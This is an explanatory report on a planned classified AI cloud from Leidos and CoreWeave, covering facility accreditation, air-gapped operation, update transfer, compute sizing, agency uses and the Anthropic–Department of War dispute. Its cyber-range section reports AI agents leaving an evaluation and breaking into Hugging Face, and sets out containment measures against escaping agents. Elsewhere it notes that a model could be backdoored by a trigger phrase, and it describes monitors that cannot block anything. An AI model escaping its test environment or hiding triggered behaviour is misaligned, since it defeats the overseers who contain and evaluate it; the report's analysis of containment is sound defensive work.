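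Leidos also partners with Second Front Systems, whose Game Warden platform lets software companies run their products in an environment that officials have already approved. This could help with the analysts' tools that Leidos and CoreWeave envision, but much less with the GPU cluster, because Game Warden's approved controls belong to a different platform.

Leidos cannot sponsor or accredit a SCIF, or waive the rules for one. It also cannot authorize the system, grant a clearance or admit anyone to a compartment. Good paperwork from Leidos can reduce the time officials spend asking for missing evidence, but the officials may still have a long queue of other projects.

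### An example: new GPUs in a cleared building

Suppose Leidos already runs an accredited SCIF for one intelligence agency. A second agency wants a CoreWeave cluster there for its field-report model. (This is invented, and neither company has described such an arrangement.) The building has its approval, but several decisions remain before anyone can load the first report:

1. Both agencies approve a co-use agreement, which lets the second one work in the first one's SCIF. It needs an end date because the SCIF belongs to a contractor. Security staff for both agencies' computer systems have to coordinate because the second agency is bringing in a new one.
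2. The accrediting official decides whether the building's approval still holds. Large power cables and cooling pipes may need new holes in the walls, which would probably count as a major modification and require a new accreditation. The SCIF may also have approval only for "closed storage", where staff lock all SCI in approved safes. This is hardly practical for a hall of racks whose disks hold SCI day and night. The second agency would normally pay for the changes needed to allow open storage.
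3. The TEMPEST specialist reviews the cluster for stray signals. Officials must also approve any radio transmitter, including a Wi-Fi chip that a manufacturer has built into a piece of equipment.
4. The government clears CoreWeave as a company if its employees will do classified work. Everyone who runs the cluster needs the right clearance and compartments. Construction workers without clearances need escorts, or a barrier between them and the working SCIF.
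5. The second agency's authorizing official approves the cluster. It can inherit the guards, locks and alarms from the building. An assessor still has to test what CoreWeave brought, such as its control software, its network and the way it separates one user's work from another's.
6. Officials approve the connection between the cluster and the network where the reports are. They may require a written agreement on how to secure it.
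7. Whoever controls the reports agrees to let the agency put them there. Under Directive 503, accepting another agency's security approval does not give anyone a right to its data.

The companies could work on some of these approvals at the same time. For example, background checks can continue while builders install the pipes. But an assessor cannot finish testing a cluster before it is in place, so a construction delay would probably delay the system's authorization too.

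### How long it takes, and how far CoreWeave has got

The official rules give little help in predicting when a SCIF will be accredited, because ODNI sets no deadline for the first accreditation. It does set a maximum of five years between evaluations and a 30-day limit for reporting a new accreditation of an existing SCIF.

In the one relevant measurement FedRAMP has published, Will reports that more than 17 months passed between the announcement of 20x and its first Class A certification. That includes the time FedRAMP needed to design the process, so later applicants may move faster. Cloudflare reached the old Moderate level in 2022 and Class D in 2026, but it did not say when it applied for Class D, so the approval time is unknown. These figures don't show how long it would take to approve a classified GPU cluster.

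On 11 May 2026, more than six months after CoreWeave announced its move into the federal market, FedRAMP's public list had 648 entries, but neither CoreWeave nor Weights & Biases was on it. By mid-November, FedRAMP counted 559 certified services, including 39 that had used its 20x process, and it had not added CoreWeave in the previous 30 days.

Those two checks leave a gap between May and October in which CoreWeave could have joined the list. But on 5 December, CoreWeave's federal page claimed no certification and still described the company's entry into the market as a plan. CoreWeave would have good reason to advertise a certification there, so it very probably has no FedRAMP certification yet.

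It is harder to tell whether CoreWeave has any of the approvals for classified work. Its federal page does not mention a facility clearance, an accredited building or an authorized system. The government keeps an inventory of SCIFs, but outsiders cannot look a company up in it. CoreWeave might have started the clearance process without announcing it.

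## How can a commercial AI cloud run in a facility cut off from the internet?

Other companies already run commercial clouds behind an air gap, meaning that the network is separated from the internet and from all less sensitive networks. Google Cloud's *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world* lists the US Air Force, the German armed forces and NATO's communications agency as customers for a version of the company's cloud that never connects to Google. It is less clear how much of its own platform CoreWeave would have to rearrange to do the same. Its staff and management systems normally run that platform from outside the customer's cluster.

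Leidos and CoreWeave have not published a design for the classified version. However, CoreWeave's detailed documentation for its commercial cloud shows fairly well what would stop working without an internet connection. The GPUs would mostly keep running, but problems would arise in the systems that configure, update and repair them.

### Racks, cooling and cables

CoreWeave's newer GPUs come in racks of 72, wired so closely together that software can treat them almost as one machine. Salvator's *NVIDIA Blackwell Now Generally Available in the Cloud* describes CoreWeave's launch of one such rack, the GB200 NVL72. On 30 September 2026, CoreWeave began offering the successor to that rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, in one region with limited availability. Nvidia lists 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors in the newer rack.

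These racks run too hot for air cooling alone, so pumps push liquid through them. CoreWeave has built its own valve assembly, Valvey, and a rack manager, Racky, which controls power and cooling for each rack. According to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Details Rack-Scale Engineering for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, the valve tracks flow, temperature, pressure and leaks, and can shut off the liquid in an emergency. None of this inherently needs the internet, but someone must be available to come in at any hour if a pipe leaks, and in a SCIF that person must have a clearance or an escort.

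CoreWeave mostly connects its racks with InfiniBand, a type of network from supercomputing that moves data with very little delay. Salvator puts the maximum size of a GB200 cluster on it at 110,000 GPUs. InfiniBand traffic stays inside the building, so this layer would work almost unchanged in an isolated facility. The monitoring might have to change, since a classified site would need its own copy of the automation CoreWeave uses to detect bad cables and failing links, or more people to check them by hand.

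### The layers CoreWeave controls from outside

Each server has a BlueField processor, a small separate computer that sits between the server and the network. CoreWeave's *Nimbus* describes the software that runs on it, also called Nimbus, which keeps customers' traffic apart without a hypervisor, sets up their private networks and routes data to the public internet.

Nimbus runs partly on the BlueField processor and partly in a CoreWeave management cluster that handles firmware upgrades, network changes and hardware checks. In an air-gapped facility, that cluster would have to be on site. For servers without a hypervisor, Nvidia recommends a setup in which administrators reach BlueField over a separate management network, so the site would need a second set of cables and switches. The authorizing official would want to examine that network closely, because anyone who controls the BlueField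 processors can change which machines can connect to each other.

The servers depend on the management cluster from the moment they switch on. According to CoreWeave's *Node lifecycle*, a server starts with no configuration of its own. It joins the management cluster, which supplies an operating system image and network settings, and then goes through firmware updates and tests before CoreWeave hands it to a customer. A facility cut off from the internet needs a local system to supply the image and settings, or its servers would power up but be unusable.

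The next layer is Kubernetes, open-source software that starts programs across many machines and restarts them when they fail. CoreWeave runs Kubernetes directly on the servers but manages the control plane, which assigns programs to machines, itself. Each program arrives in a container image, which bundles it with the files it needs. Customers often download these images from public libraries on the internet, and CoreWeave keeps copies of some in each region to speed this up.

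An isolated cluster needs its own library of software images, stocked in advance with every image its users will need. CoreWeave has published a tutorial for running such a library inside a customer's cluster, so this part is ordinary engineering. Smaller dependencies are easier to miss. For example, the certificate-management software that CoreWeave supplies can obtain security certificates from Let's Encrypt, a public internet service. An agency would have to issue its own certificates, and a team that forgot this might not notice until the existing ones expired and the machines could no longer authenticate one another.

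SUNK, short for Slurm on Kubernetes, schedules jobs. It lets Slurm, the queueing software that many supercomputer centres use, share the same machines with Kubernetes. The queue runs in the customer's cluster, from images that CoreWeave publishes. But in the self-service version, according to CoreWeave's *About Self-Service SUNK*, CoreWeave uses a control plane outside the cluster to operate and upgrade the software that sets up the queue. In a facility cut off from the internet, CoreWeave would have to move that control plane inside as well, or go back to a version that the site's own staff install and maintain.

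CoreWeave's engineers also need access when something breaks. According to CoreWeave's *Support Access Management*, they have no standing access to customers' systems. An engineer must request it, and approval lapses after eight hours. Customers who turn on the approval feature get an email with a link to a web console, where they can see what the engineer wants and why. Temporary, approved access would suit an intelligence agency very well, but the email and remote login would have to be removed. The engineer would have to work in the building or from a terminal in another SCIF with an approved classified link.

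### Storage, monitoring and developer tools

CoreWeave's storage software keeps recently used files in a shared cache on the servers' own disks, using 3 tebibytes per server by default. A GB200 rack has 18 servers, so its cache holds about 54 tebibytes. If a file isn't in the cache, the software fetches it from central storage, which may be in another region. In a SCIF, the central storage would have to be on site or reached over an approved classified network.

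CoreWeave warns that although the cache encrypts data on disk, a server's administrators can access the decrypted data. A malicious program elsewhere in the cluster might also be able to download it, so CoreWeave advises customers to run only trusted programs there. Commercial customers can accept these risks, but they are awkward for SCI because two compartments sharing a cluster might need administrators with access to both. The agency could give each compartment its own cluster, but some GPUs would then sit idle in one while people wait to use the other.

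The cache also seems to conflict with CoreWeave's description of its servers in *Node lifecycle* as "stateless", with no local data storage. The term probably refers to configuration, since a replacement server can take over without anyone copying settings across. A security officer therefore can't rely on it as evidence that the disks are empty.

CoreWeave has a more suitable product for the central store. In March 2026 it published documentation for a physically isolated storage cluster that serves a single customer. With this cluster, the agency would not share equipment with other customers, but it would still have to separate its own users.

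Mission Control monitors all of these layers for signs of failure and passes difficult problems to the engineers who built the platform. CoreWeave says this keeps training jobs doing useful work for up to 96% of their computing time. A small sealed cluster might not match that figure, which comes from a service with a large fleet and expert staff.

Some parts of Mission Control should move easily to a disconnected facility. It can already send access records to a customer's own security monitoring system, which could be in the same facility. Its AI assistant, which answers engineers' questions in Slack, would need an approved model and a different chat program.

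The top layer is the Weights & Biases tools for recording training runs, which CoreWeave includes in its pitch to federal agencies. This may be the easiest layer to bring inside the facility, because Weights & Biases has long sold a version that customers host themselves. The records still need the same protection as the training data, because they can include sample answers, and a model trained on field reports may repeat part of a report in its answers.

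### Who would run it, and where Omni fits

CoreWeave Omni is the company's closest existing product to what a SCIF would need. CoreWeave (2026) announced on 20 March that it was available. The customer owns the building and the hardware. CoreWeave installs its full cloud there as a separate region, including the control plane, storage and monitoring, and then runs it day to day.

Omni suggests that CoreWeave can package its control systems and install them in someone else's data centre. It doesn't show that they can run there without a connection to CoreWeave, and the published description doesn't mention air gaps. Neither company has linked Omni to the Leidos plan, so they may use it, adapt it or build something else.

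Google lets customers have a third-party partner operate the air-gapped version of its cloud, and Google cannot access it or shut it down because there is no physical connection. Leidos would be an obvious candidate to operate CoreWeave's platform in the same way, since it has the cleared staff. But its operators would need to diagnose a failed AI training job without sending CoreWeave so much as a screenshot. That would require months to train the operators or a few CoreWeave engineers with clearances, and probably both.

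### How an update crosses the gap

Suppose Nvidia releases a new GPU driver that fixes a security flaw. On the internet-connected side, an engineer collects the driver and everything it depends on, because an installer that tries to download a missing file will fail inside the facility. The engineer checks the digital signature, which shows who released the file and whether anyone has altered it since, and scans the package for malware and known flaws.

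The engineer also records a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file does. CoreWeave already advises customers to request container images by digest rather than by a label such as "latest", because its regional copy may be out of date. Using digests also lets staff behind an air gap confirm that the file they received is the one someone approved.

The simplest way to move data into the facility is on a write-once disc, which a courier carries in and which never leaves. Sites that move a lot of data may prefer a data diode, a fibre-optic link with a transmitter on the open side and only a receiver on the classified side. Light cannot travel back along the link, so classified data cannot leave through it. Ordinary file transfer does not work over a diode because it requires the receiving computer to confirm that each piece has arrived. Software on the open side must instead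 send without waiting for confirmation and add enough redundant data for the classified side to repair any gaps.

A cross-domain system is a guarded gateway between networks of different sensitivity. It checks each file against rules about format and content, and may rebuild a document to remove anything hidden in it. Some allow traffic in both directions. Officials have to approve the gateway and its rules for the two networks it connects.

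Inside the facility, staff recompute the digest, compare it with the approved one, and repeat the malware scan. They load the driver into the local library, install it on a few servers, and run a job there whose speed and results they already know. If the job runs as expected, they update the remaining servers in batches and keep the old version ready. CoreWeave's tools already support staged changes and rollback for server settings, which would help with these updates.

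Model weights follow the same route but raise different problems, mainly in scanning. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each is 140 gigabytes, small enough to cross a one-gigabit link in about 19 minutes. But some older file formats can run code when opened, so the gateway should accept only formats that hold nothing but numbers and labels. Even then, a developer could have trained the model to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase, and no malware scanner would find that in the weights.

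Staff therefore have to test how the model behaves. They might first repeat an unclassified test already run on the internet-connected side, since a different score could point to a damaged file or a software mismatch. Then they can try classified questions that the model's developer has never seen. Good results make a hidden fault less likely but cannot rule one out.

If a private AI company owns the model's weights, it also has to agree to give up control of them. Behind an air gap, the company can't monitor the model for misuse, fix faults the same day or withdraw it, as it usually could. Using openly published weights avoids negotiating with the company, though somebody still has to check where the weights came from.

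Moving information out of the facility is much harder than moving it in. When a program crashes, it often saves the contents of its memory, which could include part of an intelligence report, so an operator can't just email that file to CoreWeave. Someone has to remove the sensitive material and have the rest reviewed for release, or describe the fault to an engineer who can't see the file.

### What isolation costs

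Security fixes arrive later because they have to be scanned, transferred and tested first. If that takes three weeks, the cluster is always at least three weeks behind. The air gap makes many flaws harder to exploit in the meantime, because an attacker on the internet can't reach the machines, but it doesn't protect against a malicious insider or an infected disc. The Stuxnet worm reached Iran's isolated enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on removable drives.

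Repairs require a stock of parts on site. In a large commercial data centre, Mission Control can swap a broken server for a healthy one from a big pool. A six-rack site has 108 servers, so keeping 5% in reserve leaves five or six idle. The site also needs at least one spare pump, valve, switch and cable, however small it is. Spares therefore cost proportionally more for a small cluster, and a part that isn't in stock could stop a rack until a replacement is brought in.

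Failed drives generally cannot go back to the manufacturer. The National Security Agency's rules for disposing of solid-state drives that have held classified data include grinding them into particles about two millimetres across. The agency using the cloud therefore cannot exchange a failed drive under warranty unless the contract lets it keep the drive and still receive a replacement. Other components with permanent memory, such as network cards, also require a decision about whether they can be returned.

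Idle time may cost more than all of these. CoreWeave sells unused commercial capacity through "spot" pools, which are cheaper because it can take the machines back at short notice, but it can't sell idle time on classified GPUs to commercial customers. If analysts used a cluster only during a 40-hour week, it would be busy 24% of the time, and each hour of use would cost more than three times as much as on a cluster that was busy 80% of the time.

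The best way to keep the servers from sitting idle at night is to give them other work. SUNK can run Kubernetes programs and Slurm jobs on the same servers, with rules for which takes priority. An agency could answer analysts' questions by day and fine-tune models or process old imagery after they go home. This works less well if analysts on three continents use the system around the clock, because the servers are already busy at night.

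### How much computing fits in the building

An agency can do a surprising amount with one rack. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, a token being a word or part of one. Two of these go into making the prediction and four into working out how to correct the weights. Fine-tuning all of a 70-billion-weight model on 10 billion tokens therefore takes:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) = 4.2 × 10²¹ operations

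Each GPU in a GB200 rack can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. This is the rating without sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the numbers and doubles the headline figure. Real jobs also lose time to communication and memory, so assume they reach 40% of the rating. The rack then manages:

72 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 = 7.2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

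Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 58,000 seconds, or 16 hours. The model also fits in the rack's memory. Training it in the usual way takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 1.1 terabytes, plus working space, and the rack's GPUs have more than 13 terabytes in total.

The agency in the first section had twenty thousand field reports, each with a summary. At 1,500 tokens per pair, that is only 30 million tokens, and the rack could fine-tune a model on them in about three minutes. Preparing the examples and checking the result would take far longer.

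Training a frontier model from scratch with 5 × 10²⁶ operations would require about 119,000 times as much computation as the 16-hour job and take one rack 220 years. The table shows how the time for both jobs changes with the size of the site. It assumes 150 kilowatts per rack, of which the GB200 rack itself uses roughly 120 to 130 and cooling and other equipment use the rest.

| Racks | Power | Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens | Frontier training run |
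|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 MW | 16 hours | 220 years |
| 6 | 0.9 MW | 2.7 hours | 37 years |
| 133 | 20 MW | 7 minutes | 20 months |
| 893 | 134 MW | 1 minute | 90 days |

The times assume that a job splits perfectly across racks, which is optimistic, especially for the smaller job. The 20-megawatt row represents about the average size of a CoreWeave data centre at the end of 2025. Even if CoreWeave turned a whole site of that size into a SCIF, one frontier training run would take more than a year and a half. A government that wanted to train a frontier model in secret would need a different sort of project from the one these companies have described.

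The Next Web's view that accredited space is scarcer than power is convincing for fine-tuning and answering analysts' questions, provided the companies start with a proper data centre. An older SCIF is less promising because many server rooms allow only about 10 kilowatts per rack and are cooled with air. A single GB200 rack could need more power than a dozen existing racks, as well as new pipes for liquid cooling.

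Inference will probably determine how many racks an agency needs. Reading or producing a token takes about two operations per weight, so a 70-billion-weight model needs about 7.7 × 10¹⁴ operations to read a question with a 5,000-token report attached and write a 500-token answer. Inference often uses GPUs less efficiently than training. At an assumed 10% of its rated speed, one rack could handle about 23 such questions a second, enough for some 1,400 analysts each asking one a minute. AI agents that work through an archive for hours would use up that capacity much faster.

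Newer racks would help where power is short. Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as GB200. That is the manufacturer's best case for inference, so the training times in the table would not shrink by the same factor. New hardware also tends to need more firmware fixes in its first year or two, when they would be most troublesome at an isolated site, so an agency might reasonably choose the older rack.

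### Connecting units in the field

The companies mentioned "edge-to-cloud AI orchestration" in one line of their announcement but did not explain how it would work. The edge here means computers close to where data is collected, such as on a ship, in a vehicle or at a small base. Such systems generally keep training, fine-tuning and searches through large archives at the centre, where the GPUs are. A forward unit runs a smaller, trained model for jobs that cannot wait for a connection, such as translating a captured document or spotting vehicles in drone video.

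Slow connections limit what the centre can send to a unit. Over a satellite connection of two megabits a second, the 140-gigabyte model would take six and a half days to arrive. An 8-billion-weight model compressed to four bits per weight would take about four and a half hours. If the unit already has that smaller model, the centre can send an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model's behaviour. A 100-megabyte adapter would take less than seven minutes.

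The unit also has to send data back, and it usually can't send everything. An hour of video at five megabits a second would take two and a half hours to send over the same link. So the model on the drone or at the base picks out what seems important and sends a short report, perhaps with a few still images. The unit sends the full recording later over a better connection, or someone carries the drive back. This saves time, but if the small model misses a vehicle, the centre may not find out until the recording arrives.

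While the link to the centre is down, the unit stores its results with the time, the location and the version of the model that produced them. When the link returns, the unit sends urgent items first. The centre removes duplicates, since two units may have reported the same truck, and analysts correct the model's mistakes. Engineers use the corrections to fine-tune the next version and test it before sending it out. The unit keeps the old model until the new one has fully arrived and passed a short test, so that a failed transfer doesn't leave it without a model.

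CoreWeave's storage software solves an easier version of this problem. It lets a cluster read files from another region and keep local copies, which customers can load in advance. But the first read still needs a working connection, and the cache does not speed up writing. The companies would need to build or buy a queue that survives days without a connection.

Classification may be a worse obstacle than bandwidth. An agency that fine-tuned a model on SCI would normally have to protect the weights as SCI and keep them in a SCIF, not on a laptop in a vehicle. Engineers would have to either train the field model separately on data the unit is allowed to hold, or persuade officials that a particular set of weights was safe to release to a less classified network. Inspecting the weights seems unlikely to establish that they are safe.

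## What would agencies use it for, and what limits would apply?

Leidos and CoreWeave gave each proposed use a single line in their July release, and they have not described how any of the uses would work. Apart from links to units in the field, the uses are developing classified models, supporting intelligence analysts, running cyber ranges, and producing synthetic data and simulations. Agencies and their suppliers already do some of this work elsewhere, which shows roughly what each use involves and where it tends to go wrong. It is harder to say what limits would apply. The Department of War and the AI company Anthropic fought over that question in two federal courts in 2026, with opposite results.

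### Developing and testing classified models

Fine-tuning is often the quickest part of this job. For the model that summarises field reports, an agency would first agree on what a good summary contains and set aside some of its old reports and their summaries for testing. After fine-tuning the model on the rest, staff would run it on the test reports, analysts would grade the results, and an official would decide whether to release it and for what work. The agency would then have to keep checking the model, since one tuned on reports about one country's navy may do badly on reports about another country's army.

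Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security users, is a real example. The Department of War has used it since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Many of the details became public through a lawsuit, in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. According to the order, Anthropic supplies a finished model and leaves the testing to the department and outside cloud providers. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with baseline results and human answers. They repeat this for every new version, because nobody can patch a Claude model like ordinary software and Anthropic has to train a replacement.

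The order describes how the department organises the work but contains no test scores, so it doesn't show how well the models did. It does report that Anthropic needed 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance. If CoreWeave had applied when it announced CoreWeave Federal in October 2025, the same wait would last until April 2027. One company's experience is a poor guide to how long CoreWeave would wait, but it does concern the relevant kind of approval.

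Models can also fail by refusing. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners changed the arrangement so that the agency could do its work. Behind an air gap, a similar fix could require bringing in and testing a new model.

The main danger is a test that is too small or too unlike the real work. If analysts check 200 summaries and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be about 1.5%. (With no failures in *n* independent tests, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*.) At that rate, an agency that produced 10,000 summaries a month might get 150 with serious errors. This estimate also assumes that next year's reports will resemble the ones in the test, and an agency that studies foreign crises has less reason than most to expect that.

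### Supporting analysts

Suppose an analyst asks whether a foreign brigade is preparing to move. The software searches the archives the analyst has permission to read and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. The model drafts an answer with a reference for each claim. The analyst checks the references, corrects the draft and takes responsibility for it.

When drafting, a model can invent a fact, such as a date or a unit number that appears in none of the passages. References help analysts catch this if they read them, but help less when the individual facts are accurate and the inference is wrong. For example, two reports may both describe fuel trucks near the barracks, and the model may write that two sources confirm the movement, when both reports came from the same informant. An experienced analyst would check for a shared source, but a hurried one might not, and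 the purpose of the tool is to save time.

A different problem with imagery is that the things analysts look for are rare. Suppose a model examines 100,000 image tiles, 50 of which contain a missile launcher. It catches 95% of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other tiles. That gives about 48 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones, so about one alert in 22 is real. The model may still be very useful, because a person can review 1,048 tiles much faster than 100,000, but passing its alerts straight to whoever picks targets would be a mistake.

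Decision support can hide both kinds of error. For example, an officer might get a ranked list of places to send a drone without seeing that a doubtful report or a false alarm put one of them at the top.

The military already uses commercial models for work like this, including in Maven, a Palantir system. In September 2026, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than either (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael was defending a decision to drop Anthropic and offered no measurements, so I would treat his remarks as a sales pitch, though they may well be true. We also can't infer much about how often a model is wrong from its speed or popularity.

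An unnamed official told Vincent that, using Claude on a home computer, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, for giving users no way to connect other programs, build agents or bring the model into an email inbox. This is one person's estimate, and it covers only unclassified work. But GenAI.mil already offered leading models, so the problem was not the models' capability or, as far as the official could tell, a shortage of GPUs. If classified systems have the same trouble, Leidos's half of the plan, connecting models to agencies' data and software, may help analysts more than CoreWeave's half.

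### Running cyber ranges

A typical exercise on a cyber range would go like this:

1. Engineers copy part of a real network and replace the files with dummy data.
2. They plant flaws in it and keep a list, so that they know what there is to find.
3. One AI system attacks while another defends, or a single system looks for flaws and writes repairs.
4. Separate software records what each system found, missed and broke.
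5. Staff wipe the machines and restore the saved copy for the next round.

DARPA, the Department of War's research agency, used its AI Cyber Challenge to encourage systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Leidos is selling a product, Parcata, based on the same idea. Tests of such a product on a range should measure its false alarms, which waste engineers' time, and the quality of its repairs, as well as the number of flaws it finds. A repair can block the attack used in the test but leave the flaw open to a slightly different one, or it can stop the attack by disabling a feature that people need. Engineers should therefore try variations of the attack after each repair and rerun the program's ordinary tests.

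The results will also overstate how well a defender would do on the original network if the copy is too tidy. Real networks contain forgotten servers, expired passwords and machines that staff are afraid to switch off.

On 28 October 2026, Leidos announced a $99 million prototype agreement with US Cyber Command to continue developing software that cyber operators use to plan, coordinate and assess missions. Kudu Dynamics, which Leidos bought in 2025, built the software. O'Connor, the Leidos executive, said it had cut planning to less than 24 hours "in some cases", but he did not say how long planning took before or how common those cases are. The software is for planning operations and is not a range, though a range would be a natural place to rehearse the plans.

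In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anyone building a range now has to assume that the AI systems tested on it may look for a way out, including through parts that the designers did not consider part of the exercise.

An air gap would protect companies like Hugging Face by keeping such agents off the internet, but it would not protect other classified systems in the same building. Agents that escaped from a range inside a SCIF might reach intelligence files, which are more important to protect than most of what they could reach on the internet. The range should therefore have its own servers, storage and management network, with no passwords or keys that work anywhere else. It should send its records out over a one-way link. Staff should be able to cut the power from outside the range, using controls that none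 of its machines can reach.

All of this makes a range more expensive. An agency that fills idle GPU time with other jobs should be very reluctant to use the same servers for a range. CoreWeave's BlueField processors keep customers' traffic apart, but they would be a weak choice as the only barrier around software designed to break through barriers.

### Producing synthetic data and simulations

Synthetic data is useful when real examples are scarce. For example, an agency might have only 40 photographs of a new type of launcher, all taken in summer. Engineers could build a 3D model of the launcher and use it to generate thousands of images with different weather, camera angles and camouflage. They would then train a detector on these images, test it on real photographs kept out of training, and adjust the simulation to cover the cases the detector missed.

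The detector may learn flaws in the simulated images instead of the launcher's appearance. If the software draws snow too evenly, the detector could score 96% on synthetic images and far less on photographs of a muddy field in March. More synthetic images would not fix this, since their snow would be just as even. Testing on real photographs would expose the problem, but the agency turned to simulation because it had so few of them. With 40 photographs, it has to choose between using them to improve the simulation and saving them to test the detector.

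Simulations for planning have a similar weakness. Suppose officers rehearse the defence of a port 10,000 times on a digital twin, and the defenders win 60% of the runs. The margin of error is only about one percentage point, but it covers only chance. If every run assumes that the enemy will attack by sea, more runs won't show what happens if that assumption is wrong. The officers would do better to run fewer exercises under several different assumptions and see how much the result changes.

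There is also less information about this use than about the others. The companies have not explained why the work needs a classified cloud, though there are plausible reasons. A digital twin of a real base may reveal its weaknesses, and a language model trained on secret reports might copy passages from them into the synthetic reports it writes. An agency could not assume such data was harmless just because a machine produced it.

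### Who controls a model inside a classified facility

At least three parties could try to limit what an AI system does: the agency that uses it, the company that developed the model, and the company that runs the computers. Their power to do so changes a good deal once the model is behind an air gap.

Anthropic relies on three protections for the commercial version of Claude: training the model to behave in certain ways, safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that users must agree to. The training carries over to Claude Gov, but the safeguards mostly do not. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic's role on the department's systems ends with supplying the model. She also cited unrebutted evidence that Anthropic could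 not alter the model or shut it down after that.

The remaining limit is the usage policy, which is purely a contract. If an official broke it, Anthropic would have no technical way to stop the use and would probably not find out. A developer's influence over a classified system therefore comes before delivery, when it trains the model and negotiates the terms, and again when the customer wants a new version.

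CoreWeave may have more power than the developer, at least in the way it normally operates. It runs the management systems that its customers' servers depend on, so it could in principle suspend service to a customer who broke its terms. At an isolated site run by Leidos's staff, CoreWeave would lose most of that power and Leidos would gain some of it. The two companies have not published terms of use for the planned service. Their contract with an agency should specify who may suspend service, on what grounds and with how much notice, and whether a suspension could take effect during an operation.

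The agency controls nearly everything else. It decides which staff have access, what data the model may see and which tasks it may do.

### The department's "any lawful use" policy

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy in which he told officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services. The instruction appears under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". A supplier may not forbid a use that the law permits. This policy would presumably apply to a contract for the Leidos and CoreWeave cloud, and to the models on it.

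The policy leaves in place the department's own limits, such as Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. But a directive is an instruction from the department to its own people, so the department can revise it without asking suppliers. A supplier that thought officials were ignoring the directive would have no contractual right to object unless its contract provided one. The effect of a limit therefore depends on whether it appears in a law, a directive or a contract, even when the wording is the same.

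Only some intelligence agencies belong to the department. The National Security Agency is one of them, so Hegseth's policy covers its contracts, while the Central Intelligence Agency is outside the department and could agree to different terms. Both would remain subject to the laws and rules on collecting information about Americans. Leidos and CoreWeave want to sell to the Intelligence Community as well as the department, so they could run the same model for two customers that are allowed to use it in different ways.

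### How the dispute with Anthropic began

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department were already looser than its commercial ones. They allowed, for instance, the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

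In the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable.

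Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. In early March he signed formal determinations, and the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

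### The case for unrestricted lawful use

The department argues that military decisions should rest with people who answer to voters. Congress makes the law and the president commands the armed forces, and voters can remove them, but nobody elected Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, if the rules for surveillance or autonomous weapons are too loose, Congress should tighten them for everyone instead of leaving a supplier's lawyers to do it for one product.

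Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. A commander under attack could not reasonably wait for that call. Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. He wrote that the questioning "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects the questioning with the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, citing media reports in the court record.

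Anthropic's lack of remote access addresses only part of that worry. Models improve quickly, so the department will want new versions, and Anthropic decides how each one behaves. A version that performed well in every test might still hold back in a situation the testers had not imagined. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Testing cannot rule out a hidden fault in a model, which is a problem for anyone who has to rely on a supplier they no longer trust.

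### The case for developers' limits

Amodei told the department that Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He said the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail and that the company was not "second-guessing" the department's expertise. This resembles an aircraft maker telling the air force that a wing will break above a certain speed, except that Anthropic's objection was partly moral. The company said openly that dropping the limits would contradict its values.

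Amodei argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A team of analysts might once have been needed to assemble one person's movements, purchases and friendships from records that the government could lawfully hold. If a model can do the same for millions of people, a practical limit on surveillance disappears without any change in the law. Lawful surveillance then includes more than legislators had in mind when they wrote the law. Congress could take years to act, and the department would be using the tool in the meantime.

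Anthropic also disputed that it was an unreliable supplier. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation Michael complained about. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one. The restrictions were in the contract, and officials had worked under them since 2025 without recording a supply chain concern.

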